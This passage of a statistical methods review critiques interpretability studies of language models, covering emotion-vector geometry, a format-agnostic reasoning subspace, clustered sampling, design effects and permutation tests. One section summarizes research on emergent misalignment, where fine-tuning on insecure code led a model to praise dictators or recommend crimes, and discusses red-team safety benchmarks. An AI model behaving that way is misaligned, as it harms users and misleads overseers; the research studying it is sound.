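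The effect of tuning on valence changed little with the choice of ratings. It was 0.056 with the original ratings, 0.058 with all 161 emotions in NRC-VAD and 0.062 with Warriner's 126. The effect on arousal shrank from −0.083 with the original ratings to −0.042 with NRC-VAD and −0.052 with Warriner's. The valence result is therefore the best supported of these three paired results as a claim about emotions in general, although it was the smallest with the original ratings.

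### One layer later

Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their measurements about two-thirds of the way through Claude's layers, and Hollowell used the same depth. This is layer 31 of 46 in the 27B models and layer 17 of 26 in the 2B models. Because two-thirds of 26 is 17.33, which falls between two layers, Hollowell had planned in advance to check layer 18 as well.

In the base 2B model, the arousal correlation was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. This difference between adjacent layers accounts for nearly all of the apparent effect of model size. Measured from layer 18, the rise to 27B is only 0.012, and the joint bootstrap gives p = 0.50. Layer 18 is at least as reasonable a choice as layer 17 because its relative depth is slightly closer to that of the layer used in the 27B model. Layer 31 of 46 in the 27B model is at 67.4 percent depth, while layers 17 and 18 of 26 in the 2B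 model are at 65.4 and 69.2 percent.

The change between the two layers is more than seven times the standard deviation from resampling stories. Neither bootstrap accounts for this change, because both keep the layer fixed. The tuned models are less sensitive to the choice of layer. Their rise falls from 0.215 to 0.119 at layer 18, and the joint bootstrap still gives p = 0.0004. The evidence that size strengthens the arousal axis therefore comes mainly from the tuned models, though their rise also depends considerably on the layer.

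The correlation can change this quickly because arousal is divided between the second and third components. The second component accounts for 25 percent of the variance in the human arousal ratings in the base 2B model and 45 percent in the base 27B model, but the second and third together account for 52 and 56 percent. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from arousal moving from the third component to the second. Principal components are defined only by how much the vectors vary along them. When two components have similar variance, as these do (13.4 and 11.6 percent in the base 27B model), a small change in the vectors can rotate both.

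Changing the list of emotions can also rotate the components. When Hollowell computed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal matched the third component best in all six models. But six models provide little more evidence on this question than one, because they tend to change together. In 1,000 resamples of the 45 emotions, arousal matched the second component best in 25 to 36 percent of draws for each model. If the models were independent and the chance were 30 percent for each, no model would show this match in about 12 percent of draws, and all six would in fewer than 0.1 percent. In the actual resamples, no model showed it in 59 percent of draws, and all six did in 22 percent.

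Hollowell proposes measuring how well several components together predict arousal for held-out emotions, across a range of layers. This would show whether larger models contain more information about arousal or only concentrate more of it in one component. The joint bootstrap used for the scale comparison does not answer this question, because it resamples only the rated emotions and keeps the axes computed from all 171 emotions fixed.

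### A result that does not use the ratings

The first component's share of the variance can be computed without human ratings, so it uses all 171 emotions. In the base models, it fell from 31.62 percent at 2B to 29.85 at 9B and 26.73 at 27B. In the tuned models, it fell from 31.89 to 29.16 to 27.27. Hollowell had predicted a modest rise. Resampling the stories changes each share by about 0.09 points. The base models' drop of 4.88 points therefore has a standard error of about 0.13, which puts it about 39 standard errors from zero.

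This is overwhelming evidence that the drop is not an accident of the stories. It applies to these 171 emotions, and a different list could give different shares. A list with more words for terror and joy, for example, would probably increase the share of the valence component in every model. The size of this effect can be estimated roughly by treating the emotions as independent draws from a normal distribution. If s is the first component's share and q is the sum of the squared shares of all components, the standard error of s is about

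s√(2(1 − 2s + q)/n).

Hollowell's estimates of the number of dimensions imply that q is 0.145 for the base 2B model and 0.119 for the base 27B model. With n = 171, the standard errors are 2.4 and 2.2 points, about 25 times those from the stories. For two separate lists of emotions, the drop would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

But both models have the same list, so pairing should help here too. If their sampling errors correlated at 0.93, as they seem to for arousal, the standard error of the drop would be about 0.9 points, and the drop would be more than five standard errors from zero. It would probably still appear with a new list of emotions, but the margin would be much smaller than 39 standard errors. Even this margin may be overstated, because many of the words are near-synonyms. In the base 27B model, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, where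 1 means they point in the same direction. It would be better to treat each group of synonyms as a unit, as with "hammer" and "mallet".

The earlier replication contains another result that doesn't use ratings. Hollowell measured how strongly each emotion vector was active at 831,703 tokens of ordinary text, then correlated these measurements for every pair of emotions. The resulting 14,535 correlations themselves correlate at 0.907 with the similarities between the vectors. Hollowell takes this as evidence that the geometry also appears in text that Claude didn't write. But two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will be active at nearly the same tokens whatever the text is about. If the model's activations varied equally in all directions, the correlations would exactly match the similarities for any text. A comparison with text that has no emotional content would show how much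 of the 0.907 comes from emotion.

Testing whether larger models in general spread emotions over more directions requires a sample of models, and Hollowell's study has only three sizes from one family. If the three values were in random order, they would decline steadily with model size one time in six. The tuned models show the same decline, but they started from the base models, so they are not a second independent sample. Google also trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model but trained the 27B model from scratch, so the difference between them may not be due to size alone.

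## Eighteen reasoning concepts in 324 prompts

Hollowell averaged 1,200 stories into one vector per emotion, so each emotion was a single row of the matrix, whereas Yuan and Su (2026) gave every prompt its own row. They wanted to know whether a language model represents a piece of reasoning the same way in prose, code and mathematics. Their TriForm Benchmark has 18 concepts, such as *modus ponens* (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and finding a greatest common divisor. Each concept has three instances with different content, and each instance appears in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list. That makes 18 × 3 × 6 = 324 prompts.

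They gave these prompts to five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. They report that the middle layers contain a "format-agnostic reasoning subspace" (FARS), a set of 10 directions in which activations depend on the concept but hardly on the form.

### What shuffling 324 labels tests

The RDM for 324 prompts has 52,326 entries. Yuan and Su reject the entry-level test and run an item-level test with 1,000 shuffles, treating each prompt as an item.

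The RDM is compared with two hypotheses. One predicts small distances between prompts with the same concept, and the other predicts small distances between prompts with the same form. For the whole activation vector, the RDM correlates more strongly with the form hypothesis, and its correlation with the concept hypothesis is only 0.10 to 0.20. Within the 10 FARS directions, the concept correlation is 0.32 to 0.37 and the form correlation is 0.01 to 0.12. A control subspace built to capture form has a form correlation of about 0.63 and a concept correlation of about zero.

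These correlations have different maximums. If a hypothesis only divides pairs into "close" and "far", and f is the share labeled close, its rank correlation with a matrix of distinct distances cannot exceed √(3f(1 − f)), which is 0.39 for the concept hypothesis and 0.64 for the form hypothesis. A concept correlation of 0.37 is therefore close to its maximum. Nili and colleagues recommend another rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, for hypotheses with many ties. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* explains that the usual measures are more likely than tau-a to score a simplified hypothesis with ties above the true one. Tau-a's maximum is also below 1 here.

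The concept hypothesis calls 2,754 pairs close, and they are of three kinds.

| Two prompts with the same concept | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same instance, different forms | 810 | 29% |
| Different instances, same form | 324 | 12% |
| Different instances, different forms | 1,620 | 59% |

The test could be significant even if the model represents nothing about reasoning, because prompts that share content are not exchangeable with the rest. One instance of *modus ponens* has the premise that if it rains, the ground is wet, and the French version has the same premise, with *il pleut* and *le sol*. A model that represents only rain and wet ground will represent the two prompts similarly. Likewise, a problem about 48 and 18 can keep those numbers in every form.

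The test can detect even a slight effect of this kind. The concept hypothesis has equal groups and therefore no item effects, so by the variance formula for item relabelings, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of at most 0.0044. A correlation of about 0.007 is therefore significant at the 5 percent level. If the 810 same-instance pairs were the closest in the matrix and the other same-concept pairs were no closer than average, the correlation would be 0.11. A sixteenth of that effect would be significant, and the full effect would account for the lower end of the 0.10 to 0.20 range that Yuan and Su found.

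Pairs with the same form can also be close for a superficial reason. Yuan and Su generated the prompts with a program, so the three instances of a concept may share a template. Their published Python version of *modus ponens* is a function named `modus_ponens`. If the 324 pairs with the same form were also among the closest, the two kinds of pairs together could produce a correlation of 0.16.

### Moving whole instances

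Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, separated shared content from shared meaning in a test with simple arithmetic. They compared expressions in numerals with expressions in English words. "5+3" and "five plus three" have similar representations in Llama 3, but Wu and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the model only matched numerals to their names. They therefore also compared "5+3" with "two plus six", which has the same value but different numbers. These pairs were less similar than exact translations but still more similar than pairs with different values. (Sums with the same value may also tend to have numbers of similar size, which could account for some of the similarity.)

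The equivalent test for TriForm would leave out pairs from the same instance. To exclude shared templates as well, it would compare only the 1,620 same-concept pairs that differ in both instance and form with the 41,310 pairs that differ in concept and form.

The shuffling should also respect the design. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes two ways to shuffle grouped data. An analyst can shuffle observations within each group, or move whole groups and keep the order inside them. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) extended this to groups nested inside other groups. They test the null hypothesis using only rearrangements that preserve the dependence in the data, but warn that having fewer rearrangements may reduce power.

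Shuffling concept labels within each form would keep three prompts per concept in every form, but shuffling all 324 labels freely does not. With the real labels, 324 pairs of prompts from the same form share a concept label, compared with about 452 on average after a free shuffle. Because prompts in the same form are close together, this slightly favors the shuffled labels, which makes the free shuffle a conservative test here.

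However, a separate shuffle for each form would split up the six versions of an instance. The English and French sentences about rain would usually end up under different concepts, and their similarity would again count as evidence for the real labels. Using the same shuffle in every form avoids this by moving each instance as a block of six prompts. The 810 same-instance pairs then count as "same concept" in every shuffle, so they cannot make the real labels look better than the shuffled ones. There are about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to divide 54 instances into 18 groups of three, so the permutation floor is not a problem.

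A significant result would show that, for these 18 concepts, instances of the same concept resemble each other more than chance allows, but not that this is true of other concepts. Shuffling whole concepts cannot test whether the result generalizes, because moving all 18 prompts of a concept together leaves the same pairs labeled "same concept". The alternatives are to bootstrap the concepts or collect new ones. Schütt and colleagues found their item bootstrap accurate at 40 stimuli, well above the 18 concepts here. The concepts are also related, since they come from five domains (arithmetic, logic, relations, causes and space), with three or four in each.

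Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, used a design in which shared content matters less. They wrote 30 logical structures, each with 8 to 16 steps, on 20 topics in four languages. About 4 percent of the pairs with the same logic are translations on the same topic, compared with 29 percent same-instance pairs in TriForm. The vectors mostly reflected language. In the smallest Qwen3 model, average similarity was 0.85 for texts in the same language, 0.30 for the same topic and 0.26 for the same logic. But when they compared the changes from one step to the next, average similarity was 0.17 for texts with the same logic and 0.07 or 0.08 for the same topic or language. When they put the steps in random order, the similarity for the same logic fell to 0.02.

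### At most seventeen dimensions

To find FARS, Yuan and Su average the 18 prompts for each concept and run a principal component analysis on the 18 averages. They keep the first 10 components, which account for 85 to 87 percent of the variance between the averages. They conclude that the structure relevant to reasoning occupies about 5 to 10 dimensions of a space that has 1,600 to 4,096.

Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, so 18 points span at most 17 dimensions, however many units the model has. If the averages varied equally in all 17, the first 10 components would hold 59 percent of the variance. The actual share is much higher, but with so few concepts it isn't enough to tell 10 dimensions from 30. If a model's representations of reasoning concepts in general varied equally in 30 to 34 dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts that the first 10 components of 18 randomly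 drawn concepts would also hold about 85 to 87 percent.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived how strongly the sample limits the measured dimension. They use the participation ratio, a soft count of dimensions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, it is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

With D equal variances and no others, the ratio is D. For P items and Q units, the measured value is approximately given by

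1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true.

With 18 concepts and a true dimension of 50, the measured dimension is about 13, whether the model has 1,600 units or 4,096. With 180 concepts, it would be about 39. The formula assumes large samples, so it is only rough for 18 items, but it shows why a larger model does not help. The smallest of the three numbers, here the number of concepts, has the most influence on the result.

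Chun and colleagues also tested this on Llama 3. They took activations for 483 sentences in each of nine languages, from layers with 4,096 units, and estimated the dimension from smaller and smaller subsets of the sentences. The ordinary estimate fell as they removed sentences, and correcting for the number of units made almost no difference. Correcting for the number of sentences, by leaving out products in which the same sentence appears twice, kept the estimate nearly constant. The same correction would work for reasoning concepts, although an estimate from only 18 would be noisy.

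Yuan and Su also support the low dimension by varying the number of components from 1 to 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, the concept correlation rises from 0.27 with one component to 0.35 with five and 0.37 with ten, then levels off as it approaches its maximum of 0.39. The curve shows that 10 directions are enough to tell 18 concepts apart, but more concepts might need more.

### Concepts left out of the extraction

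FARS also has a circularity problem because its extraction uses the same concept labels as the test. Each prompt makes up an eighteenth of its own concept's average, so it will lie partly in the direction of that average whatever the prompt contains. If the activations were pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, this overlap alone would place every prompt about √(4096/18) ≈ 15 standard deviations along its own concept's direction, and the concepts would form perfect clusters. Real activations vary in far fewer dimensions, so the effect is smaller. Yuan and Su's permutation routine does not correct for it, because the routine starts from a finished RDM and does not repeat the extraction with shuffled labels.

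They avoid the circularity by testing on concepts that played no part in the extraction. They remove three, six or nine concepts, find the subspace from the rest, and measure the concept correlation among the removed ones, with 10 random splits for each number removed. This test comes closest to addressing whether the result extends beyond the original concepts.

| Concepts left out | Highest possible correlation | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
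|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The correlations decline as the number of left-out concepts rises from three to nine, a decline Yuan and Su describe as graceful. The maximum declines too, because a smaller set of concepts has a larger share of same-concept pairs. Relative to the maximum, the correlations do not decline, and are about half of it with three concepts left out and 53 to 62 percent with nine. The drop is between the first row and the others. Mistral reaches 95 percent of the maximum on the concepts used to build the subspace but at most 62 percent on new ones.

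The result is still substantial. With nine concepts left out, same-instance pairs could produce a correlation of at most 0.16 alone, or 0.22 together with same-form pairs. The correlations for all three models exceed 0.22, so some prompts that share neither instance nor form must be closer than average. These prompts might share a keyword, such as "gcd", which appears in the English version of that problem and could easily appear in the Python version.

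Three details make the result harder to interpret:

- Nine averages span at most 8 dimensions. With nine concepts left out, the test therefore cannot be of a 10-dimensional subspace.
- A classifier also identified the left-out concepts, with an accuracy of 29 to 45 percent in these three models. Yuan and Su compare this with a chance level of 5.6 percent, or 1 in 18. If the classifier chose only among the left-out concepts, chance would be 33 percent with three of them and 11 percent with nine, and GPT-2 XL's 38 percent with three would be barely above it.
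- The left-out concepts usually have close relatives in the extraction. Even with nine left out, a concept has an 88 percent chance that at least one other from its domain remains, as when set intersection is removed but set difference stays. Leaving out whole domains would be a stricter test, though there are only five.

### Does the signal grow with scale?

Yuan and Su also claim that the concept signal grows with model size. Within FARS, the concept correlation is 0.317 for GPT-2 XL with 1.6 billion parameters, 0.357 for Qwen2.5 3B, and between 0.366 and 0.368 for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last three values are so close to the maximum of 0.39 that they have little room to differ.

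Most of the increase is between GPT-2 XL and the other models. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and differs from the others in training data and design as well as size. Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. The larger one has the higher correlation, but that would happen half the time by chance.

The trend is also less regular without the extraction. Yuan and Su report a classifier's accuracy within FARS and its improvement over the whole activation vector. Subtracting the improvement from the accuracy gives the accuracy on the whole vector, which is about 33 percent for GPT-2 XL, 53 for Qwen 3B, 60 for both Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B, and 54 for Llama 8B. The classifier is about as accurate on Llama 8B, the largest model, as on Qwen 3B.

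If the 324 prompts were independent, an accuracy of 54 percent would have a standard error of 2.8 points. If a model always got the 18 prompts for a concept all right or all wrong, the standard error would be 11.7 points, because there would be only 18 separate outcomes. The standard error for real prompts falls somewhere between these values. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluating language models, cites a finding that allowing for repeated sampling of the same item can more than triple the usual standard error. All five models received the same prompts, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but it would still cover only five models.

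Zhou and colleagues found no such growth when they compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The similarity between texts with the same logic showed no steady trend by any of their measures. When they measured it by the curvature of the path that the activations follow from step to step, the similarity was 0.53, 0.46 and 0.53. This is a better comparison of sizes than Yuan and Su's because all three models belong to one family, but it does not refute their result, since they measured something else on other prompts.

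### Patching ten directions

To test whether the models use FARS, Yuan and Su run a model on a problem in one form, such as English, and copy part of its activation vector into a run on another form, such as mathematical notation. They then count how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stay the same.

| What they replace | Top-ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| 10 random directions | about 99% |
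| The 10 FARS directions | 90–96% |
| The 10 directions with the most variance | 60–74% |
| The whole activation vector | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su interpret the second row as evidence that information about the concept is interchangeable between forms. But replacing directions that the model doesn't use would also leave its output unchanged, as the random directions show. They therefore also remove the FARS directions. This changes the predicted probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 means no change) of 0.05 to 0.43, so the directions do affect the output. Removing the directions that carry form has a larger effect in every model, between 0.70 and 2.02.

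Engels and colleagues used a stricter test. They moved Monday to Thursday's position on the circle, and the model had to give a different, predictable answer to pass. The equivalent here would be to copy the FARS directions from a problem about a different concept and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

Every confidence interval for the FARS patching results lies entirely below its estimate, an inconsistency that is unexplained. Yuan and Su computed the intervals by resampling whole concepts 5,000 times, which is the right unit to resample.

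| Model | Share of tokens preserved | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.904 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.922 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.943 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.955 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.89–0.92 |

A bootstrap interval should contain the estimate from the same data, because bootstrap averages cluster around the original average. These intervals do not, and neither the table's caption nor the bootstrap code explains why. The estimates and intervals may cover different data. An appendix gives the same 0.955 for Mistral, but only for patches from English to mathematics at the best layer, while the study patched between four pairs of forms. Intervals covering all four pairs would be lower. The gap between FARS and the directions with the most variance is too large for this discrepancy to reverse the comparison, but the printed intervals cannot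 be used to show the uncertainty of the headline figures.

When Yuan and Su replace the whole vector, patches from English to mathematics preserve three to four times as many tokens as patches from English to code, in all five models. They attribute this to a boundary between declarative reasoning, which states what is true, and procedural reasoning, which states what to do, and add that safety training in prose may therefore transfer poorly to code. The items for this claim are the six forms, and only Python is procedural. If one form differed from the rest for an unrelated reason, such as its punctuation, there would be a one in six chance that it was Python. Testing the explanation would require other procedural forms, such as recipes or step-by-step instructions in English.

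## Clustered samples: vignettes, prompts and model families

TriForm's 324 prompts about 18 concepts are a clustered sample. Such a sample contains less information than the same number of independent observations, and how much less depends on how similar the members of each cluster are. In three studies from 2026, the clusters are vignettes on the same topic, answers to the same question, and models from the same family.

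### The design effect

Recall that an average over n items with m prompts each has a variance of V_item/n + V_prompt/(nm), with one term for differences between items and one for differences between prompts for the same item. Let r be the items' share of the total, V_item/(V_item + V_prompt). This is also the correlation between two prompts for the same item. Written in terms of r, the variance is

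(V_item + V_prompt)/(nm) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The first part is the variance of an average of nm independent observations. The second, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases that variance. Dividing nm by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. It is nm when r is 0, and n when r is 1 because repeated prompts then add nothing. For values of r in between, it rises with m but never exceeds n/r.

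### Six models and 96 vignettes

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tests whether language models recognize emotions or only emotion words. Keeman wrote 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion without naming it, such as one about a table set for two with an urn on one side. The vignettes cover eight emotions, with three topic domains for each emotion and four vignettes per domain. The grief vignettes, for example, are about bereavement, the loss of a career and the end of a relationship. Keeman tested three models from the Llama and Gemma families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

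In all six models, a classifier could separate the emotional vignettes from 96 neutral ones almost perfectly. The geometric test measured whether vignettes for one emotion resemble each other across domains more than they resemble vignettes for other emotions. Testing eight emotions in six models gave 48 p-values, and none was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The two lowest, both for grief, were 0.004 in the base Gemma model and 0.006 in the larger tuned Llama model, and the correction raised both to 0.144.

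Keeman considers it notable that grief came out lowest in two models from different families. If all 48 tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least two p-values below 0.01 would still be 8 percent. The tests are also not independent, because both models read the same 12 grief vignettes. If those vignettes share some accidental feature, such as a detail the writer tends to use in sad scenes, that feature could bring them closer together in every model.

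The tests also had little power. In Keeman's simulations, 12 vignettes per emotion gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.009 in cosine similarity. Most of the observed differences were between 0.001 and 0.005, for which Keeman estimates the power at 20 to 40 percent.

Using six models did not make up for this, because each test used only one model and its 12 vignettes. This gave 48 weak tests, which needed a stricter correction than eight tests would have. Pooling the models would have helped only to the extent that their errors were independent. The design effect for an average over k models is 1 + (k − 1)r, where r is now the correlation between their sampling errors. That correlation was about 0.93 between Hollowell's Gemma models, which would make six models equivalent to 1.06 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 1.7. The correlation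 for Keeman's models is unknown, but three of the six are tuned versions of the other three.

Keeman therefore asks for 12 vignettes per domain instead of 4. If the standard error falls with the square root of the number of vignettes, this would lower the smallest difference detectable with 80 percent power from 0.009 to 0.0052. The table uses a normal approximation and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, before any correction for the number of tests.

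| True difference in similarity | Power with 4 vignettes per domain | Power with 12 per domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 40% | 77% |
| 0.003 | 21% | 42% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 12% |

Tripling the vignettes would be about enough for a difference of 0.005, but 80 percent power for a difference of 0.001 would take 81 times as many. (The threshold of 0.009 can't apply equally to every model. In the tuned Llama model, the difference for grief was 0.154, and its p-value was still only 0.006, so similarities in that model must vary much more.)

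New vignettes would help much more if they came from new domains, because scenes in the same domain may have a lot in common besides the emotion, as twelve scenes of bereavement might. If vignettes in the same domain correlate at 0.3, the present 12 vignettes per emotion, which cover three domains, have an effective sample size of 6.3. Adding eight more to each domain gives 36 vignettes with an effective size of 8.4, whereas 36 vignettes in nine domains have an effective size of 18.9.

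Keeman describes the comparison but not which labels the test shuffled. A shuffle of individual vignettes could choose the 12 grief vignettes from the 96 in about 600 trillion ways, but it would treat four scenes of bereavement as independent. A shuffle of whole domains would keep each set of four together. There are 24 such sets and 2,024 ways to choose the three for grief, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/2,024, or about 0.0005. That is low enough for a single result to survive the correction for 48 tests, which requires about 0.001. If a whole-domain shuffle compared grief with only one other emotion, such as rage, there would be six sets and 20 ways to choose three. The p-value could not go below 0.05, so the reported 0.004 could not have come from that test.

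Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the vignettes alone and plans a follow-up in which several clinicians validate them. For a claim about emotional scenes in general, the vignettes also form a single cluster because they share one writer.

### Eight questions and 400 answers

A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as 6,000 samples of insecure code, may start to praise dictators or recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for its cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences between the activations gave a small set of directions that might represent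 the speaker's character.

Training on bad advice made 27.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout training, the figure was 0. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent.

The evaluation used 83 prompts. Eight were standard questions from the original research, with 50 answers each, and the other 75 had four answers each. That makes 700 answers per trained model and 2,100 across three training runs. Nadaf treats the prompt as the independent unit, because answers to the same prompt are correlated and "treating them as independent would inflate every sample size".

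If the 2,100 answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around 27.7 percent would run from 25.8 to 29.6. Nadaf's interval, which allows for the clustering, runs from 21.3 to 34.6. About 174 independent answers would give an interval that wide, so the design effect is about 12. With an average of 25 answers per prompt, this corresponds to an r of roughly 0.45, though the answers were not evenly spread across prompts. The table applies that r to different ways of collecting answers, assuming that the prompts are a random sample.

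| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 14.3 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 17.4 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 143 | 3.7 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 2.2 |

With eight prompts, increasing the number of answers per prompt from 50 to 500 reduces the standard error by only 0.1 points. Spreading the original 400 answers over 80 prompts would cut it by almost two-thirds. In Nadaf's study, the eight standard questions received 57 percent of the answers but account for 8 of the 83 prompts in the average. Keeping those questions does allow comparison with earlier work.

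Clustering also weakens the evidence from finding no misaligned answers. If the 2,100 answers were independent, finding none would put the true rate below 0.14 percent with 95 percent confidence. If each prompt either always or never produced a misaligned answer, there would be only 83 independent observations, and the upper bound would rise to 3.5 percent.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result on a safety benchmark should change one's beliefs, assuming "approximately independent" trials. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the evidence favors a harm rate of 0.5 percent over one of 1 percent by a factor of about 14. If those prompts were 104 requests, each in five wordings that always gave the same outcome, the factor would be 1.7.

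### Flipping signs

When a study measures two conditions on the same prompts, the natural permutation test is a sign-flip test:

1. For each prompt, average the answers in each condition and subtract one average from the other.
2. Average these differences over the prompts.
3. Give each difference a random sign, plus or minus, and average again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and compute the p-value as in any other permutation test.

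If the conditions do not differ, swapping their labels for any one prompt only changes the sign of that prompt's difference. There are 2ⁿ possible sign patterns for n prompts, so eight prompts have 256. If every difference is in the predicted direction, only the original pattern gives an average that high. The permutation floor is therefore 1/256, or 0.0039, for a one-sided test and 2/256, or 0.0078, for a two-sided test. A one-sided test needs at least five prompts to reach the 5 percent level, and a two-sided test needs at least six.

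Some prompts may contribute nothing to a sign-flip test. In one of Nadaf's experiments, each model gave 400 answers to the eight standard questions, and three of those questions never produced a misaligned answer in any model. Flipping the signs of their zero differences has no effect, so only 32 distinct patterns remain, and the smallest possible p-value rises to 1/32 (0.031) one-sided or 0.0625 two-sided. A two-sided test of misalignment rates on those eight questions therefore could not have been significant at the 0.05 level, whatever the models did on the other five. The 83-prompt evaluation avoids this problem because the trained model gave misaligned answers to 58 of the prompts without the intervention and to none with it.

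The choice of unit affects another of Nadaf's results, from an experiment in which the intervention kept training from changing the weights along certain directions. To measure the effect, Nadaf used 195 pairs of ready-made answers to 75 prompts, each pair with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and recorded how strongly the model favored the misaligned one. A one-sided sign-flip test over pairs gave an effect of −0.541 with p = 0.033, while the test over prompts gave a larger effect, −0.647, with p = 0.052. The evidence is about equally strong in both cases, but only the first p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, because the test over pairs counts some prompts two or three times.

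Treating related observations as independent can also produce false evidence that an effect is absent. Nadaf tested whether editing the weights could reduce misalignment without equally reducing the model's ability to write a villain's lines. With answer pairs as the unit, the confidence interval lay within a range of differences Nadaf had decided in advance were too small to matter, but with prompts as the unit, it extended outside that range. Nadaf therefore reports finding no difference, but does not claim that the two effects are equivalent.

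### Twenty-one models from five families

A sample of models can be clustered too. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures of how similarly a language model represents different languages. A good measure should predict transfer, meaning how well a model does a task in other languages after training on it in English. They tested this on 21 models, five each from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3 families, plus SmolLM3.

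One measure, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), measures how similarly each unit responds to a sentence and its translation. Its rank correlation with transfer was 0.839. When the researchers shuffled the transfer scores freely among the 21 models, the p-value was 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can give. When they shuffled the scores only within each family, the p-value was 0.405.

The free shuffle tests whether ANC and transfer are related at all. It assumes that the 21 models are exchangeable, which they are not, because models in a family share an architecture, training data and a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). The five OPT models learned mostly from English text, and they score low on both ANC and transfer. A free shuffle scatters their transfer scores among the other families, so the test treats these similar models as five independent observations.

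Holmström and colleagues list example models from all five families. With only the largest listed model from each family, the rank correlation is 0.80, nearly as high as with all 21 models. But five models can be put in only 120 orders, and 8 of them give a correlation at least that high, so p = 0.067. Using the smallest BLOOM model instead of the largest gives a correlation of 0.90 and p = 0.042. Both p-values are hundreds of times larger than 0.0001. Holmström and colleagues say the effective number of independent models for comparisons between families is "closer to five". Leaving out OPT alone lowers the correlation for ANC from 0.84 to 0.64.

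The within-family shuffle moves transfer scores only between models in the same family. SmolLM3 is the only model from its family in the sample, so its score stays fixed, which leaves 120⁴ possible arrangements, or about 207 million. All of them preserve the differences between families, so the shuffled correlations remain high, and about 40 percent were at least 0.839. This test checks whether the order of the models within their families adds to the overall correlation. For ANC, the test gave no evidence that it does. The differences between families could have many causes, such as the amount of multilingual text in the training data.

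The only measure to pass this test was interlingual local overlap (ILO), which reflects how often a token's nearest neighbors come from other languages. Its correlation with transfer was 0.90 (p = 0.014 within families). Correcting for the four measures would raise the p-value to 0.056.

A p-value of 0.405 doesn't show that ANC is unrelated to transfer within families. The correlations in the four larger families were as follows.

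| Measure | BLOOM | OPT | Qwen3 | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| ILO | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

ANC predicts transfer well in three families and in the wrong direction in the fourth. Shuffling within families gives p = 0.405 when the test statistic is the overall correlation, which gives more weight to families whose models are spread widely across the ranking of all 21. The same shuffle gives p = 0.031 when the statistic is the average of the four family correlations, which weights the families equally. That average is 0.475 for ANC, and only 3.1 percent of the within-family arrangements have an average that high. The second result is weak evidence, because the statistic was chosen after the results were known and ANC is one of four measures. For ILO, the equal-weight test gives p = 0.0017.

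Neither version tests whether the relationship would hold in new families. For that question, each family is one observation, and the smallest p-value a sign-flip test over four families can give is 1/16, or 0.0625. ILO's four correlations give a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. Its within-family result is good evidence about BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and XGLM, but testing more models from those families would not show whether it holds in others.

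Holmström and colleagues also compared languages within each model. Nine languages in 21 models gave 189 data points, and permutation tests within models gave p < 0.001 for every measure they could calculate for a single language. But the nine languages were the same in every model. If Spanish is close to English in most models and also transfers well in most of them, the 21 models largely repeat one result. Shuffling the languages separately in each model would treat those repeats as 21 independent results. Applying the same shuffle to every model would preserve the repetition, and because nine languages have 362,880 possible orders, the smallest possible p-value would still be far below 0.001.

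### New wordings or more repeats

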